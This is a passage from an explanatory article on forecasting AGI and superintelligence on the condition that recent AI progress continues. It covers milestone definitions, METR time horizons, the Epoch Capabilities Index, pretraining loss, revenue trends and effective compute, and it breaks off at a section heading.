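# Forecasting AGI and Superintelligence If AI Progress Continues at Its Recent Pace

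## What a forecast "if progress continues" says

A forecast of artificial general intelligence (AGI) estimates when AI will do almost all cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled humans. Related forecasts concern artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far better than the best humans at almost all of those tasks. No accepted theory predicts how much computing power or how many new ideas either would take, so many forecasters start from the recent pace of progress and work out when AI would get there if that pace held. These forecasts are conditional, meaning they give the date or probability of an outcome if some condition holds, without estimating how likely the condition is.

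In January 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that "if the exponential continues", it "cannot possibly" take more than a few years for AI to outdo humans at practically every task. He added that continuation "is not certain", though a decade-long track record supports it. Elsewhere in the essay he put "powerful AI" perhaps one or two years away but allowed that it could be "considerably further out".

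Hedges like these are easily lost in retelling. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quoted the sentence with its caveat, but also credited Amodei with a "strong belief" that such AI would arrive within a year or two. In *On the Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, pointed out that Amodei had written "could" rather than "probably will be". Mowshowitz himself put the chance of powerful AI by the end of 2027 at under 10% at the time.

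Benjamin Todd attaches a different condition in 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, which the careers-advice organisation updated in October 2026. "Absent a major pause", Todd puts roughly 40% on AI with transformative effects within the next few years, 30% on progress starting to slow around 2029 but such AI still arriving before 2036, and 30% on everything else, including decades in which AI remains a tool. Todd adds that the figures can move by 25 percentage points depending on the day. Because Todd doesn't estimate the chance of avoiding a major pause, the first two figures can't be added to get an overall probability of transformative AI before 2036.

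### Conditional probability

The probability of an outcome A given a condition C is the share of the cases with C in which A happens too:

P(A | C) = P(A and C) / P(C)

In an invented example with 100 equally likely futures, the trend holds through the end of 2030 in 30 of them, and AGI arrives by then in 27 of those 30. The conditional probability of AGI if the trend holds is therefore 27/30, or 90%. In the other 70 futures the trend breaks, but AGI still arrives by the end of 2030 in 4 of them. By the law of total probability, the overall probability of AGI by then is (27 + 4)/100, or 31%. A forecaster can therefore consistently give AGI a 90% chance if the trend holds and a 31% chance overall. Two people who agree on the 90% can also disagree sharply about whether AGI will arrive by the end of 2030, because only one of them expects the trend to hold.

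Forecasters sometimes publish conditional forecasts whose condition they think probably won't be met. In April 2025 *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, described a fictional company that builds superhuman AI within about two years. A companion piece, the AI Futures Project's *Takeoff Forecast*, estimated how quickly stronger systems would follow if a "superhuman coder" existed in March 2027. It also assumed that training compute would not grow, which hardly anyone expected. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, recalled in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) having a median of 2030 for that coder, the date by which its arrival seemed as likely as not. In November 2025 Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to the scenario "to prevent misunderstandings", saying that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later.

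### The milestones

A forecast also needs an outcome that people could recognise if it happened. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists half a dozen meanings of AI "timelines", including when the first system with a given capability arrives, when it affects the physical world, and when human decisions stop mattering. The term "AGI" is loosely defined too, and Amodei's "powerful AI" is a demanding version of it. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* reproduces his definition, in which the system works through a computer as a remote employee would and carries out tasks lasting days or weeks by itself, more skilfully than the most capable humans.

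The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, uses narrower milestones. In the order in which the group expects them, they are:

| Milestone | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | A leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | A company would rather keep only automated researchers than have the world's best human researchers without AI |
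| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| ASI | AI's lead over the best humans is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

The Automated Coder and the SAR differ in research taste, the skill of choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from their results. Both milestones concern only AI research, so a SAR could in principle be mediocre at law or medicine and need not be AGI. The group uses "AGI" to mean TED-AI, which sets a somewhat higher bar than the definition above, which refers to skilled humans.

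The forecast depends a good deal on the milestone. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on November 10, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a SAR in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". They put the probability of TED-AI before 2028 at 35–65%. Mowshowitz thinks a SAR in 2027 is somewhat less likely than not.

Some of the disagreement is about how long it would take to get from one row of the table to the next. In his reply, *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), Karthik Tadepalli notes that people with long timelines often dispute the step from SAR to TED-AI. They argue that AI would still have to collect data in fields outside AI research, and that automated AI researchers could not speed this up much. Tadepalli is undecided about this argument, but he is right that evidence of faster AI research does not rebut it. Anyone who accepts the argument can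 agree with the SAR forecast and still reject the TED-AI forecast.

### Three meanings of the condition

Forecasters can mean any of three things by "if progress continues." Amodei is referring to a trend, Todd to events that might interrupt it, and others to what goes into making AI.

Sometimes "if progress continues" means that the inputs (computing power, money and the number of researchers) keep growing. Forecasters have followed training compute most closely, which is the number of calculations used to train a model. In training, a program repeatedly compares the model's predictions with real data and adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the error, so a developer with more compute can train a larger model on more data. By 2020 researchers had published "scaling laws" showing that each time training compute multiplied, prediction error fell by a predictable amount, down to some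 floor. These laws are patterns found in data, not laws of nature. According to 80,000 Hours, training compute then grew more than fourfold a year, and each tenfold increase brought a steady gain across many tests. When OpenAI gave a coding model 100,000 times more compute, the model solved progressively harder problems. When GPT-4 appeared in 2023, it did not surprise people who knew this research.

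Scaling laws gave forecasters a reason to treat growing inputs and growing capability as nearly the same assumption. The two differ because lower prediction error does not translate into useful skill in any fixed way, and because much of the progress also came from better algorithms. Forecasters therefore often use "effective compute", which is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms.

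The phrase can also mean that measured capability keeps rising at its past rate, whatever the cause. This is the plain reading of Amodei's sentence. A forecaster using this reading picks a measure, such as the length of task that AI can complete, fits a line to past results and extends it, without having to explain why the results improved.

The phrase can also mean only that nothing stops development, such as a pause, war or economic crash. Todd's estimates assume this. Even careful forecasters have left this condition vague. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project admitted that it had not made clear whether its dates allowed for government intervention. Its supplementary materials implied that they did, but some of the forecasters were explicitly assuming that they did not. Since then its forecasts have been conditional on AI development going "as fast as is technically feasible", which the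 group considers more informative than guessing how likely various degrees of slowdown are.

The condition that progress continues can matter a great deal. In the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, superintelligence would have come in 2030, but decisive action by the US and Chinese governments delays it to 2040. The group offers the scenario as a recommendation, so the ten-year delay reflects what it hopes governments could do, not how likely they are to do it.

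AI progress has recently slowed by one measure and sped up by another. 80,000 Hours reports that growth in pretraining, the first and traditionally largest stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text, has slowed somewhat since early 2025. Developers found that they could gain more from other methods, above all reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. Yet the length of coding and research tasks that AI can complete, which doubled every seven months before 2024, has doubled every four months since. If a 2024 forecast was conditional on pretraining continuing to grow at its old rate, that condition would have failed even though capabilities improved faster.

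Growth in inputs can also slow without any interruption to development. The AI Futures Project names limits on chip production, investment, recruitment and energy, any of which could slow the growth of AI capabilities. Todd thinks the computing power available for training might grow by only about 50% a year from 2029, mainly because a single company, ASML, makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. Todd's condition of no major pause would then still be met, even though inputs were growing more slowly than before.

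The trend could also bend while the inputs keep growing. It would bend downwards if new ideas became harder to find faster than the research workforce grew, and upwards if AI took over more of the research. The November forecasts by Lifland and colleagues show how much this matters. When they extended the recent rate of improvement in AI's research taste in a straight line, they got a SAR in July or September 2027, depending on how they treated uncertainty. Their fuller model, restricted to simulations that match one estimate of how much AI already speeds up research, gave a median of February 2027, partly because it lets AI speed the work up further. With a second restriction, based on the smaller speed-up in May 2026, the dates moved later again. Both calculations assume that nobody deliberately slows down, but only the straight-line one assumes that the recent pace merely continues.

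The conditions also depend on one another. Tadepalli suspects that much of the recent acceleration at Anthropic came from unusually fast growth in the computing power its researchers use for experiments. If so, the faster trend will last only as long as that computing power keeps growing unusually fast.

### Where the uncertainty goes

A measure that keeps doubling at fixed intervals eventually passes any finite level, and a forecaster can calculate when. So once the forecaster chooses which level counts as AGI, the probability that AGI arrives by the calculated date, given that the trend continues, is close to 1. This is how Amodei can write "cannot possibly" about something so uncertain. The near-certainty comes from assuming that the trend will continue, and people who doubt the conclusion can dispute either that assumption or the chosen level.

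The required level is often little better than a guess. In April 2026, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Daniel Kokotajlo lowered his requirement for an Automated Coder because a new Anthropic model had impressed him. He had required AI to complete, at an 80% success rate, tasks that take a human three years, and he cut this to tasks that take one year. If task length doubles every four months, this change alone brings the date forward by about six months. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, doubt whether any finite task length corresponds to an Automated Coder. If none does, a trend of steady doubling never reaches the milestone.

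Revenue forecasts have the same problem. 80,000 Hours puts the yearly revenue of frontier AI at around $100 billion, growing more than threefold a year. It assumes that systems earning $10 trillion a year would be close to AGI, which gives a date around 2030. Todd calls the $10 trillion an order-of-magnitude guess. A year earlier, the AI Futures Project used $100 trillion in a similar extrapolation, while noting that nobody knows what level of revenue would indicate AGI. At threefold growth, using the higher figure makes the forecast date about two years later.

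If the condition is only that nothing stops development, far more of the uncertainty stays inside the forecast. In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues each gave dates for the Automated Coder, all on the condition that AI goes as fast as is technically feasible:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
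| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The three share a model, and their early dates are within months of each other, but their late dates are forty years apart, even though the forecast includes no pause or government slowdown. Lifland leans later than the model for technical reasons. It may contain unnoticed mistakes, and good training data may turn out to be scarcer than it assumes.

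## How the recent pace of AI progress is measured

To extend a trend, forecasters need to express past progress as a series of numbers. They mostly use four measures: the length of task that models can complete, a combined score across many benchmarks (standard tests for AI), the error models make when predicting text, and the revenue of AI companies. All four show progress, but at different speeds, and only some show it accelerating.

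### Time horizons

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the best-known measure, the time horizon. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, noticed that AI agents struggle more with stringing many steps together than with single steps. It also found that the time a human expert needs for a task strongly predicts whether a model will succeed at it. The time horizon is therefore the length of task a model can complete, measured in human working time.

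METR starts by timing people with the relevant expertise on a suite of software and reasoning tasks, some lasting seconds and others many hours. The average time of the successful attempts becomes the task's length. AI models then try the same tasks, and METR fits an S-shaped curve to each model's successes and failures. Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, a long critique of how people measure AI, writes the curve as:

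P(success) = σ(α(log h − log t))

Here t is the time a human needs to complete the task, h is the model's horizon, and α sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns any number into a probability, and σ(0) is one half. The model therefore has a 50% chance of completing a task as long as its horizon.

The same curve also gives the much shorter task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, so a quoted horizon should specify its success rate. The forum post *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports that when OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, METR put its 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon at 25 minutes. The curve is symmetrical in the logarithm of task length, so it also implies a 20% chance of success on tasks of about twelve and a half hours. The gap was wider for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, for which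 Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives 14 hours at 50% and one hour at 80%. If horizons double every four months, a fourteenfold gap means that models reach a given task length at 80% about 15 months after they reach it at 50%.

The longest time horizon doubled about every seven months until 2024, which is growth of a little over threefold a year. Since then it has doubled about every four months, or eightfold a year. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* puts recent growth at tenfold a year, using Time Horizon 1.1, the enlarged task suite that METR released in January 2026.

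METR added longer tasks to the suite, but models soon became too capable for it to measure well again. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the new version had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14. In March 2026, Ajeya Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* put Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explained that the suite had few very long tasks and that METR had often guessed how long they take people instead of measuring it. When a model succeeds at nearly every task, there is also little data on where its success rate drops to 50%. Todd expected Anthropic's next model, Claude Mythos Preview, to have a horizon of about 40 hours, but the longest task in the suite took 30.

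METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 20, 2026), adds that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays The Information's account that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that task length still doubles roughly every 3.6 months. That is tenfold growth per year, the same rate as on the January suite.

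Models did worse on open-ended tasks. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, and most of METR's older tasks can be checked this way. Nobody has shown that time horizons double at the same rate on tasks that rely heavily on judgment.

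#### Which errors change the trend

An error in the horizons matters for a forecast mainly if it changes over time. If METR's human testers were all twice as slow as typical professionals, every horizon would be twice too long, but the doubling time would be unaffected. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis while allowing for errors in the human times. A consistent error as large as the differences between testers would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting failed human attempts raised them by 28–47%, but the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version. The doubling time could still be biased if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger testers, because the long tasks would then look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR.

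The gap between test tasks and real work is harder to dismiss. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolated METR horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google have released about their own staff's use of AI. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's real-work horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Others inferred the extrapolated horizons from a different index, so part of the gap may come from that conversion. If the ratio stayed at 33, real work would trail the tests by about five doublings, or 20 months at the recent rate. But Naam also reports that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's real-work horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolation did. If that continues, adding a fixed delay to a forecast based on a METR doubling time won't correctly predict when AI will automate real research.

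### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single benchmark covers only a narrow range of ability. Early models score near zero on it and later ones near 100%, and after that it can't register any progress. The research group Epoch AI gets around this by combining dozens of benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each model one score. The method, item response theory, comes from human testing. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the distance between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty:

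score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is the benchmark's "discrimination", meaning how sharply scores rise as capability passes the difficulty. When α_b is 1, a model scores 27% if its capability is one unit below the benchmark's difficulty, 50% if the two are equal, and 88% if its capability is two units above. Epoch knows only the scores, so it finds the capabilities, difficulties and discriminations that together fit them best.

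Two models can be compared even if they were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as results from other models link the benchmarks they were tested on. These links are sparse, since Lewis counts about 50 benchmarks and about 200 models, and most of the models have been tested on only a minority of the benchmarks. Epoch sets the scale by convention, fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

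The best ECI score grew about 90% faster in the two years after April 2024 than in the two years before, and Epoch AI dates the acceleration to that month. Epoch also dates a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons to October 2024. Its *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested the finding of acceleration with eight possible growth curves, including a straight line, a line with a bend, and a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. Epoch fitted each curve to the early data, checked how well it predicted the next six months, then added another data point and repeated the test. Each prediction therefore used only earlier data, as a real forecast must.

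Progress had sped up on three of the four measures (the ECI, METR's horizons and a combined mathematics index). Two separate straight lines gave the best predictions, one for ordinary models and one for "reasoning" models, which generate intermediate steps before answering. Reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so the test supports a speed-up in 2024 but doesn't show whether progress keeps accelerating.

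The fourth measure, based on a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, had no speed-up. Models get only five attempts and no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that developers haven't trained them for such conditions. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, which makes an acceleration hard to detect. The three measures that did accelerate draw heavily on programming and mathematics, so the ECI, like the time horizon, is biased towards work that a computer can check.

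The ECI's single number also hides differences between subjects. In autumn 2026 GPT-6 Astra had the top score, 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* splits the index by subject and finds that Astra led in mathematics with 170, but Fable led in software engineering, 167 to 164. A forecaster who expects AI to speed up AI research should care more about the software score. A high score also does not mean that a model would be a good employee. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two that now lead the ECI, met Epoch's standard for employees.

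### The jump at Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic calculates its own version of the index, the AECI, from benchmarks that probably include more coding and agent tasks than the ECI's. In spring 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview about two months after Opus 4.6, and the new model's gain on the AECI equaled about six months of progress at the earlier pace. But Todd noted that outside estimates of Mythos's ECI score were roughly on trend.

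A commenter on Todd's essay pointed out that the two results rest on the same evidence. The outside estimate converted Anthropic's own AECI figures into ECI points to compare Mythos with models from OpenAI and Google. Anthropic had been behind on the ECI, so Mythos was a leap for the company but not obviously one for the field. Todd thought the most likely explanations were chance, catching up, or an unusually large increase in training compute that Anthropic couldn't repeat. Mythos cost users about five times as much, which suggested a model about five times larger.

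Later data make it less likely that the jump at Mythos was purely a one-off. In November, METR published AECI scores for several unnamed Anthropic models as part of the assessment on which Lifland and colleagues based their SAR forecasts that month. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the forum user dprkay (2026) replotted the scores and found that a jump at Mythos fits quite well if the slope afterwards is also 1.63 times steeper. This figure is rough because dprkay had to guess which of the models belonged to the Mythos family.

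Forecast dates depend a lot on whether Mythos was a one-time jump or a lasting change of slope. For a milestone that was 24 months away on the old trend, a jump that packed six months of progress into two would bring the date forward by four months. A slope 1.63 times steeper would bring it forward by more than nine months, and the gain would be larger for a more distant milestone.

### Pretraining loss

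AI developers have an older and more precise measure, pretraining loss, which they rarely publish. During pretraining, a model assigns a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word. The loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the word or piece that actually came next. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. Researchers often convert loss into perplexity, e^loss. A perplexity of 4 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words.

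In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's loss trend back to GPT-3.5. He proposed that companies set common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. On December 4 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with Anthropic's own curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Loss falls over time in both curves, but each company measures it with its own code, so only the slopes can be compared, not the levels.

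Loss is useful for predicting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but it leaves out everything the model learns afterwards through reinforcement learning. Kaplan illustrated this with models that have nearly equal losses and very different AECI scores. The Japanese news site oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists the figures:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Claude models | 130 |
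| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | nearly the same | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | nearly the same | 140 |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

Anthropic's models barely improved in loss between Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, but they gained ten points on AECI. Epoch's public index shows almost the same gain, from 130 to 142. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points worse. OpenAI built GPT-4.5 mainly by scaling up pretraining, whereas it trained o3 to reason.

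Kaplan also warned that a developer can shift the measured loss by changing its training set-or the format of the test. A limit on loss would also push companies towards reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. For forecasting, the more serious problem is that loss leaves out the effects of reinforcement learning, so someone extrapolating loss in 2024 would have missed the change that sped up the other measures.

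### Revenue

Todd calls revenue a favourite "benchmark" because it depends on what customers will pay, which makes it harder to game than a test score. Todd found that frontier AI revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at a rate of eightfold a year in the first months of 2026. These figures exclude Google's Gemini because outsiders can't separate its revenue from the rest of the company's.

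A change in market share can produce the acceleration in those figures even if no company is growing faster than before. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. Suppose one company earns $10 billion and triples its revenue every year, while another earns $1 billion and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue goes from $11 billion to $40 billion, then $190 billion, then $1,270 billion. Combined growth rises from 3.6-fold to 4.8-fold to 6.7-fold, though neither company's growth rate has changed. So a forecaster can't tell from combined revenue whether AI is improving faster. The forecaster needs to know whether the faster-growing company will keep its rate once it makes up most of the market.

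Short periods are even less reliable. Todd reports that Anthropic's revenue tripled in the first quarter of 2026, which would multiply it by 81 if it continued for a year. Todd thought this unsustainable, partly because there wasn't enough computing power to serve the demand. By October, 80,000 Hours was using a rate of just over threefold a year for the whole field.

Revenue also lags capability and does not rise in proportion to it. Companies need time to build products around a model and to change how their staff work, and competition can push prices far below what the work is worth to the buyer. Lewis notes that coding agents changed software engineering while coding benchmarks were following their usual trend. Models may have been good enough months earlier, before there were products that made full use of them.

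### How the choice of window changes the pace

"The recent pace" depends on where a forecaster starts counting. In August 2025 Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, gave three doubling times for METR's horizons. Together with the rate reported in November 2026, they give:

| Window | Doubling time | Growth per year | Time to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
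| Long-run average to 2025 | 210 days | 3.3× | 23 months |
| 2024 | 185 days | 3.9× | 20 months |
| January to August 2025 | 135 days | 6.5× | 15 months |
| METR's November 2026 update | 3.6 months | 10× | 12 months |

A forecaster who uses the long-run average expects the next tenfold gain to take almost twice as long as one who uses the latest figure. ErnestScribbler's corrections to the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10%, so for this measure the choice of period matters far more than errors in the human times.

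The past year alone gives a doubling time similar to the one in the last row. Opus 4.5, from November 2025, had a horizon of about five hours, and by November 2026 the best models had reached about 40 hours, a working week. That is three doublings in a year, or one every four months. But METR changed its tasks twice during that year and the latest horizons are uncertain, so one year of data isn't enough to distinguish a doubling time of four months from one of three and a half.

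Estimates of the pace are especially sensitive to the choice of dates when the period begins or ends at one particular model. On December 16, 2024, the highest ECI score in Epoch's table was 136.4, for OpenAI's o1-mini. The next day OpenAI released the full o1, which scored 142.3. By November 18, 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached 154.0. The best score therefore rose at 19 points a year if measured from December 16, but at under 13 if measured from December 17. Fitting a line through many models reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. Early scores are also very uncertain. Epoch's interval for the original GPT-4 runs from 115 to 133, which is wider than a year's progress at the current rate.

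Longer windows average out such accidents, but they also mix periods in which developers were doing different things, so choosing a window involves a claim about what caused the speed-up. If it came from reinforcement learning and developers keep finding gains there, a window starting in 2024 is the better guide to the next few years. If those gains run out, the long-run average may be more accurate.

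### Whether the scales have equal units

The ECI has risen in roughly a straight line since 2024, while time horizons have risen sharply. People therefore see steady progress in the first measure and explosive progress in the second. Lewis argues that both show essentially the same trend on different scales, and that neither scale measures capability itself.

Describing progress as steady or accelerating requires a scale with equal units, where each extra point stands for the same amount of improvement. The Celsius scale has equal units, but exam marks don't. Someone who gets 6 out of 10 is probably better at mathematics than someone who gets 4, but not 50% better. Lewis contends that every AI measure is like an exam mark in that it can rank models but can't show how far apart they are.

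Treating minutes of time horizon as units of capability leads to odd results. METR put Opus 4.5 at 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 at 719. On that scale, the 426-minute step between them would be a bigger advance than all AI research up to Opus 4.5. Lewis suggests that the exponential trend arises partly because the time a human needs rises very steeply as tasks get harder. On METR's suite, each extra 6% of tasks that a model solves roughly doubles its time horizon, so steady gains in the share of tasks solved look like exponential growth in the horizon.

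William Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) re-analysed data on 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty for AI rises evenly with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. It found that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

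Lewis's most damaging suggestion is that the acceleration of 2024 may be an artefact of the tests. METR's suite combines very short tasks, each a single software action, with longer ones that need many actions. Suppose a model's success rate on single actions rises from 90% to 99%. On a task with ten such actions, its chance of success rises from 0.9^10, or 35%, to 0.99^10, or 90%. The same improvement therefore produces a small gain on the short tasks and a huge one on the long tasks. Models were moving from the short tasks to the long ones at about the time their horizons began to grow faster. The ECI also combines two different kinds of test. Benchmarks released from 2024 on have about 1.5 times the discrimination of older ones, and many test the multi-step reasoning that the new models were good at. Both accelerations might therefore result from how the tests are built, in which case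 they would not corroborate each other.

Lewis admits that the evidence for this is "far from conclusive". Newer benchmarks may really discriminate better, in which case the ECI's method would correctly account for that. WeirdML's lack of acceleration fits Lewis's and Epoch's explanations equally well. Kaplan's example supports a real change, at least on the kind of work these tests cover. Developers adopted a new training method in 2024, and models with the same pretraining loss then improved a great deal. It remains unclear how much of the 90% is real.

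#### What this does to a date

Unequal units are less of a problem for date forecasts than for claims about how fast AI is "really" improving. A date forecast estimates when a measure will pass a threshold, and applying the same order-preserving function to both doesn't change that date. For example, the crossing happens on the same day whether a chart shows hours or the logarithm of hours.

A straight line on one scale is a curve on another, so a forecast depends on the scale used to extend the trend. Past results give some guidance on which scale to use. OpenAI's o3 had a time horizon of 92 minutes in April 2025, and GPT-5 had one of 137 minutes in August. Extending that trend to November 2026 gives about five and a half hours if the horizon grows by a constant number of minutes per month, and about 12 hours if its doubling time stays constant. METR's update, on a harder suite, put the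 best models at about a working week. Both forecasts were too low, but the one based on a constant gain in minutes was much further off. Extending the trend by doublings only requires them to keep arriving at a regular rate, even if each one represents a different gain in intelligence.

The relationship between task length and difficulty may change beyond the tasks METR has tested. Fithian found a flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, and models could meet another, or a steep one, between a week and a year. The risk grows with the distance between today's horizon and the level the forecaster has picked for AGI. It is greatest for a forecast that extends the acceleration as well as the trend, because that forecast assumes that the bend of 2024 came from AI and will continue. If the bend came from the tests, the faster doubling time might still hold for long tasks, but there would be no reason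 to expect it to keep shrinking.

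## What has driven the pace and how long the inputs can grow

How well the faster pace since 2024 predicts the next few years depends on what caused it. Developers can improve a model by using more computing power or by using it more efficiently. Computing power and efficiency have both grown very quickly, but some of that growth came from changes a company can make only once. The rest depends on money, chips, electricity and skilled people, none of which can keep multiplying indefinitely.

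### Effective compute

As a formula, effective compute is:

E = C × A

C is training compute, and A is how efficiently that compute is used relative to some starting year. If researchers find a way to get the same test scores with a third of the compute, A triples. A developer who adopts the new method can then use its existing chips to train a model that would previously have taken three times the compute.

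In the standard calculation, as 80,000 Hours presents it, training compute grows about fourfold a year. Developers spend 2.5 times as much each year, chips become about 1.3 times as powerful, and adapting them to AI work adds another factor of 1.3, for a total of 4.2. The compute needed for a given level of performance has also fallen tenfold every two years, or a little over threefold a year. Multiplying 4 by 3 gives a 12-fold increase in effective compute each year.

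At that rate, effective compute grows about 250,000-fold in five years. 80,000 Hours estimates a similar increase, 300,000-fold, between GPT-2, which in 2019 could just about stay on topic for a couple of paragraphs, and GPT-4. If the trend held, developers could make another jump of the same size by around 2028.

Newer estimates give algorithms a larger role. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) puts the gain in algorithmic efficiency at about sixfold a year. With compute still growing fourfold, effective compute would grow 24-fold a year, and a 300,000-fold increase would take four years instead of five. Algorithms' share of that growth, measured on a logarithmic scale, would rise from 44% to 56%. A forecaster who accepts the newer figure should therefore worry somewhat less about a chip shortage.

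C and A aren't independent, although the formula treats them as separate. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) discusses algorithms that help only a little in small training runs but much more in large ones. In an example with made-up numbers, a new model design makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations and 4 times as efficient at 10^25. Someone measuring progress at the larger scale would credit the whole fourfold gain to the algorithm, even though most of it appeared only because compute had grown. If compute stopped growing, some of the measured algorithmic progress would stop too.

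Compute also helps researchers find better algorithms in the first place, because they need it to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt for this:

rate of software progress ∝ L^0.55 × R^0.45

L is research labour and R is the compute available for research and development. Doubling both doubles the rate of progress. Doubling labour alone raises it by only 46%, because there isn't enough compute to test many of the extra ideas right away. The exponents are rough, and Tadepalli says his main conclusion doesn't depend on this particular equation. But any formula in which researchers need experiments will link the two halves of the standard sum.

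### Pretraining, reinforcement learning and thinking time

Between GPT-2 and GPT-4, the largest gains came from using far more compute in pretraining. 80,000 Hours estimates that GPT-4's final training run cost about $40 million. Amodei has projected that a model as far beyond GPT-4 as GPT-4 was beyond GPT-2 would cost about $10 billion.

Pretraining grew more slowly after early 2025 but may have sped up again. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports a METR estimate that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. Measured capabilities did not speed up to match, and researchers disagree on why.

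Reinforcement learning became the main source of new gains in 2024. The developer lets a model write out its reasoning and reinforces whatever reasoning led to a correct answer. This hardly worked before 2023 because models made so many mistakes that they rarely reached a correct answer, which left little to reinforce. Once pretraining had produced more reliable models, progress was fast. On GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions that people with PhDs in the field can mostly answer, GPT-4 did only slightly better than guessing in 2023. OpenAI's o1 scored 70% a year later, about level with the PhDs.

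The method also eased a shortage of training data. A developer can have a model attempt 100,000 mathematics problems, keep only the correct solutions and use them to train the next model, which can then solve harder ones. 80,000 Hours says models are making some progress even where answers are hard to check, as in business strategy, but that this takes more compute.

#### Why reinforcement learning can't repeat its early growth

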